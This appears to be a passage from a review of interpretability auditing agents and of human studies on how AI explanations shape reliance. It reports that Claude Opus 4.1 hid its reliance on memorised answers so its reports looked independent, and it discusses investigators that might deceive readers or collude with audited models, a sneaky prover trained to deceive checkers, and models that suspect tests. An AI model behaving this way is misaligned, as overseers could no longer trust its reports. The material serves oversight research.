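In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first value and adds the second. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. When the investigating agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

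Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 points. They judged each claim by the measured change rather than by the agent's explanation, counting it as true if the change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They dropped the cases in between.

A second agent then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The figures are AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing:

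| Predicting agent | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B. Neither making more tool calls nor automatically adjusting the prompts and settings overnight changed the result.

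The agents did pay attention to the tools. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch. The user hadn't named a channel, so Gemma filled in "xqc". The NLA's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, such as xqc, so the agent predicted that changing a default setting elsewhere in the prompt would make no difference. But Gemma had copied "xqc" from that setting. The agent had leaned towards the right answer when it read only the transcript.

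To see what was missing, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the NLA's descriptions for statements that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. It found one for only 3 of 479 true claims. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but not that one led to the other, so they showed what the model represented but not how it reached its answer. Less direct clues appeared for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones, and using them barely improved predictions made from the transcript.

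Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether auditors need NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which supporters could say is the tool's purpose, rather than choosing between them. They used four cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause, including the replies in Russian. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training ended before the NLA paper came out, for five possible explanations. For every case and both models, the cause was among the first three suggestions at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have unintentionally included the most helpful details. Still, auditors may need less help thinking of explanations than deciding which one is right.

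The test leaves out tools that might do better, such as attribution graphs. The agents could only read activations, because an agent that steered the model would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. All the behaviours also had causes that an edit to the prompt could reveal. It is harder to tell whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected a test, since no simple edit would show this. Karvonen and colleagues see their result mainly as a bad sign for such cases.

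### Marking an agent against published answers

Another way to evaluate an agent is to give it a problem that people have already solved. Haklay and colleagues took six published circuit analyses and had GPT-5 judge whether their agent's descriptions matched the human ones. The agent did fairly well, but so did a system that received one fixed batch of results and couldn't run any experiments. Either the experiments added little, or the score, which covers only the final description, didn't reflect what they added.

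The human answers were not always reliable. One published analysis described an attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. A score based on agreement with the published analysis would have penalised the agent for finding this discrepancy.

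An agent can also have the answers before it investigates. Without running any experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads involved in the Mary-and-John task and what each one does. It had not mentioned this during the investigation, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so most of its reports contained nothing to alert a reader. It also got some heads wrong, which made the reports look like independent work.

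To find out whether the agent used its evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with shuffled ones:

result shown to the agent = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

When α was above 0.7, the agent's accuracy fell sharply, so it wasn't working from memory alone. At lower values, its accuracy hardly changed. The agent may have relied on memory there or recognised the pattern despite the noise.

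Claude could sometimes guess a paper's findings without knowing the paper. For a task about which object is in which box, it proposed an algorithm similar to the published one before seeing any results. Researchers have described only a few kinds of attention head in detail, so an informed guess has a good chance of being right.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should leave the model's output almost unchanged. They swap the weights that determine where each head looks, then separately the weights that determine what it copies, and average the two effects:

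distance between two heads = ½ × (change in output from the first swap + change from the second)

If the changes are 0.1 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. The agent's descriptions sort the heads into groups, and a standard formula, the silhouette score, measures how well those groups fit the distances:

score for one head = (distance to nearest other group − distance to own group) ÷ the larger of the two

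Both distances are averages over the heads in the group. A head with a distance of 0.2 to its own group and 0.5 to the nearest other group scores (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. A head closer to another group than to its own gets a negative score. Across five tasks, average scores ranged from −0.28 to −0.18 for random groups, −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's groups, and 0.02 to 0.21 for the human experts' groups. The agent did better than random but usually worse than the experts.

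An agent can do well on this measure by remembering a paper only if the paper's groups of heads fit the model. But the measure scores only the groups, so an agent that grouped the right heads together but gave them all the same wrong description would get a perfect score, and a person would read that description. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

### The investigator is opaque too

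In the chocolate audit, Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 using a verbalizer that had started as a copy of that version, and Opus 4.6 graded the reports. People can't read any of these models' reasoning from their activations. An auditor who doesn't trust the target's account of itself has no obvious reason to trust Sonnet's account of the target. She could ask another agent to investigate Sonnet, but she would have the same problem with that agent.

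This regress is a practical problem. An agent's report explains how the agent reached its conclusion, so it is a self-explanation, like a chain of thought. Models often follow a hint without acknowledging it, and an investigating agent can likewise be influenced by things it leaves out of its report. Claude may have done this when it didn't mention the circuit it had memorised. An agent might even deliberately deceive its readers or collude with the model it is investigating.

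One reply is that people don't need to understand the investigator if they can test what it predicts. Anyone who doubts the explanation of Gemma's error can rename the parameters and count the mistakes. In CHIVE, another language model does the counting, but a person could read 30 responses in a few minutes. Testing stops the regress for claims that lead to a clear experiment, but there may be no experiment to run for a claim such as "the model suspected a test". A successful prediction also doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful, as with the rule about patients over 65. How well an explanation scores can also depend on who makes the predictions. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weaker models predict it but misled stronger ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

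People could come to trust an investigator without understanding how it works if it reliably found hidden behaviours that researchers had planted. Doctors can rely on a blood test in the same way, without understanding its chemistry, if it has given the right result on enough samples with known contents. This works only if the planted cases resemble real ones. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, although all the groups had the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which training method best imitates future models. A published set of cases also becomes less useful once descriptions of it appear in new investigators' training data.

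The auditor could also compare several tools. For example, an attribution graph supported the NLA's account of the rigged code tool. Such agreement is weaker evidence when the tools share a weakness, because they can all be wrong together. In CHIVE, the oracle, the NLA and the SAE all tended to push the agent towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. When a tool changed the agent's answer about an edit that did matter, the change was towards "no effect" 67% to 82% of the time. The agent also chooses which tools to use and which results to report.

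An agent leaves a record of its experiments, which a person can check without knowing how the agent works internally. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable, and a saved list of prompts and results makes that possible. But Haklay and colleagues' agent made 6,382 tool calls in a study of six tasks. A person could rerun a sample of those calls but would have to trust the rest.

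## What explanations do to the people who read them

A person has to decide what to do about an investigating agent's report. In the hospital, an explanation is useful only if it helps a doctor follow the model's good recommendations and ignore its bad ones. A doctor can misread a true explanation, and a false one can make a bad recommendation look well founded. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how users respond to explanations and distinguishes measures of the explanation itself from measures of its effect on people. Nearly all tests of feature labels, oracles and NLAs measure the explanation itself.

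### Predicting a model and knowing when to follow it

One possible effect on people is simulatability, which researchers can measure as a gain:

simulatability gain = share of the model's outputs a person predicts with the explanation − share predicted without it

If a doctor correctly predicts 60 of the model's 100 recommendations unaided and 75 after reading explanations, her accuracy has risen by 15 percentage points. But a doctor who learns that the model recommends a scan for every note from the chest clinic can predict those recommendations perfectly and still not know whether a particular patient needs a scan.

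Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and explanations raise the share of answers that people accept from 70% to 85%, whether the answer is right or wrong:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
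| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without explanations | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 56 + 6 = 62 |
| With explanations | 68 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 68 + 3 = 71 |

People now accept 12 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones, so they make 9 more correct judgements. A company could advertise this as proof that the explanations work. But people tell right answers from wrong ones no better than before, and they would have made 80 correct judgements out of 100 by accepting every answer. If the AI were right only half the time, the same rise in acceptance would leave their correct judgements unchanged at 50 out of 100.

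*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) describes a similar problem in earlier research. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with help from an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so using it without the people would have been the most accurate option.

Asking people how much they trust an AI is also not enough, because it measures their attitude rather than whether they actually rely on the AI. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports that full explanations raised people's trust compared with no explanations, which is good only if the AI deserved the extra trust.

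### Apartment prices and beer reviews

Rudin's case for readable models would be stronger if people made better decisions with them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted facts about each one. The model used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and only some participants could see the weights as well as the predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

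In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-fact model with hidden weights. On ordinary apartments, following either model would have made participants' estimates more accurate.

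The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the cause was on their screen. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected mistakes better when they had estimated every price before learning about the model. That improvement is less certain, because it comes from comparing separate experiments.

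Bansal and colleagues had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blindly following it wouldn't be the best strategy. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. When LIME also highlighted the words behind the answer, they reached 88%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explanations written by an expert also did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence.

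These averages combine opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, explanations improved performance by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious mistakes.

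### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

People might still benefit from explanations when they are inspecting a model instead of taking its advice. LIME became well known partly for showing that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Anyone who sees the snow highlighted can tell what is wrong, but the hospital's letterhead is a harder case because the engineer doesn't know that it matters.

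In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could find such a fault. They trained some image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. The explanations were saliency maps, lists of the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes.

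The researchers warned only some participants about possible irrelevant cues. None of the explanations reliably led unwarned participants to reject a flawed model. Among those who were warned, only concept activation helped, and only when the cue was visible. This makes sense because users have to think of a concept, such as stripes, before they can test for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal an unknown cue, and proposes a way to score how well an explanation method does this. But a person looking at the explanations may miss a difference that shows up in the score.

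An NLA's output can include a concept the auditor hasn't thought of, as with the Russian replies, but the auditor still has to notice it among the other claims, many of which may be false.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model's explanation gives readers an argument that they would have to work out for themselves from highlighted words. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of when people check a chatbot's claims, mentions a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions.

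In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of text that users of reasoning models may see. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems, which came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups. The last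 column subtracts the third from the second:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

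Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, while the full chain of thought made them accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones. By this measure, the chain of thought helped people as much as the two-sided explanation did. All the differences are uncertain, because each percentage comes from about 100 judgements and chance alone could shift it by ten points either way. The main results include no tests of statistical significance.

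The participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the chains of thought. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after seeing R1's answers, which it had played no part in producing. A chain of thought isn't always faithful, but it was at least part of R1's own process.

People didn't judge answers better when they found the text helpful either. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose chain of thought they rated helpful, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. For chains of thought they rated unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers and were correct 66.7% of the time. Palod and colleagues warn against crediting the unhelpful texts for this higher accuracy, because most of the answers that came with them were wrong. A confusing chain of thought may have been a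 sign that the model was struggling.

### Designs that help readers catch mistakes

Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that an explanation improves decisions mainly when it lets a person verify the answer. For example, anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by tracing it. An argument that a film review is positive gives the reader little to check beyond the review itself.

Some models are built so that people can check an intermediate step. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts with ordinary names, such as the wing colour of a bird in a photograph, and then uses them to choose its answer. If the model gets the colour wrong, the user can correct it and see whether the answer changes. The concepts are also a more trustworthy explanation than a description written afterwards, because the model actually uses them.

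*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes a test of such models with experts. Those who could see the concepts but not correct them agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. Those who could correct the concepts initially agreed 66% of the time. Their agreement rose by almost 13 points after they made corrections, and their final answers were more accurate than the other group's. People without expertise also agreed with the model more after making corrections, but their accuracy improved only if they had been given an inaccurate model. They may have followed the model when they were unsure.

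Stating uncertainty can also help. Steyvers and colleagues varied how certain a model's explanations sounded. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This approach depends on the model having a reasonable estimate of its own accuracy.

Contrasting explanations give readers a reason to hesitate, but hesitating helps only if they can find a better answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations that included the case for the second most likely answer only when the AI was unsure. In those cases, people agreed with the AI less often, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

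According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when a response included sources or contained inconsistencies. An editor who removed the inconsistencies to make an explanation read better would also remove a useful warning. A language model could do the same when it combines conflicting NLA descriptions into one smooth summary.

Software could also check for signs that someone is relying too much on an AI. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people did three tasks with a chatbot that the researchers had seeded with plausible misinformation. The people whose answers contained the most misinformation frequently went back to the chatbot's responses as they worked. An interface could use such patterns to interrupt only the people who need it.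 But people can also be too sceptical. *The Decision to Verify* also cites work in which people hesitated to follow models much more accurate than they were, even when the models gave explanations.

### Training a model to write checkable text

All these designs change how people see an explanation. Developers can also train a model to write text that is easier to check, a property called legibility. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. Their method repeats three steps:

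1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a written solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to write solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The verifier trains again with the new solutions included.

The sneaky role gives the verifier persuasive mistakes to learn from. Without it, the helpful prover might find a phrase that the verifier always accepts, and training would not make the verifier any stricter.

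Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions to people who had little time to check them. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although that prover had trained only against a small model, and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The same procedure therefore produced text that was either easier to check or better at deceiving people, depending on the reward.

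People found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. Two months after the paper, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. Palod and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now all seem to show similar summaries. A summary may be pleasant to read, but it can leave out the step where a mistake occurred.

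A perfectly legible solution can still be unfaithful, as Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was. Legibility training helps people decide whether an answer is right, which is often all they need, but it doesn't help them find out whether the model suspected it was being tested or had a hidden goal.

Bazzani and Mossing added an accuracy reward to NLA training with a similar aim, but nobody measured whether it made false claims easier for people to spot. A prover-verifier version would need a way to label descriptions of activations as true or false, and claims about a model's motives usually can't be checked against a known answer.

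### When people read a model's internals

In a few experiments, people saw information taken from a model's activations. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write the instructions for an emotional support chatbot. Before talking to the chatbot, about half of them saw a circular chart of how strongly the model's activations pointed in directions for traits such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity.

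People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 on average. But they felt no better able to predict the chatbot's behaviour than people without the chart, revised their instructions no more often, and ended up with chatbots that had similar traits. The people with the chart reported more trust in the chatbot, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13. This difference is weak evidence that the chart raised trust, because that group started out slightly more trusting and trust changed by about the same amount in both groups.

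The experiment didn't test whether the chart improved simulatability, because participants predicted their chatbot's traits only before the chart appeared, and the researchers compared those predictions with the chart's scores instead of the chatbot's behaviour. The scores were also less reliable for some traits than for others. In a test on artificial instructions, the requested level of a trait explained at least 73% of the variation in the scores for empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for making things up. Still, the chart was a useful warning for at least one participant, who had asked for honesty, saw that honesty had little weight in the chart, and then got false information from the chatbot.

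Reading a chart of traits is still very different from reading several paragraphs about what a model was thinking. Barez and colleagues call methods that describe activations in ordinary language particularly accessible and understandable for human users, which is plausible but untested. In no known published experiment have people read descriptions from an activation oracle or an NLA and then predicted the model's behaviour or decided whether to rely on it. The human teams that audited the chocolate-recommending model came closer to real use, but they had several methods available, so we can't tell from their success what any one kind of explanation contributed.

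Most studies use a language model in place of human readers. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to train better SAEs, tested this substitution for feature labels. Three people did the same task as GPT-5 mini, predicting whether features would be active, and agreed with it 97.3% of the time. This supports using the model to judge labels, but it doesn't show that people would react to an NLA's account of a model's motives the way a language model would.

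Karvonen and colleagues have already collected prompts, edits to those prompts and the measured effect of each edit, which is much of what a proper experiment would need. One group of auditors could predict the effects from the transcript alone, and a second could do so with an NLA's descriptions as well. A third group should get descriptions from an unrelated conversation, rewritten to fit the subject. If the third group became as confident as the second, the prose would be the source of the confidence.
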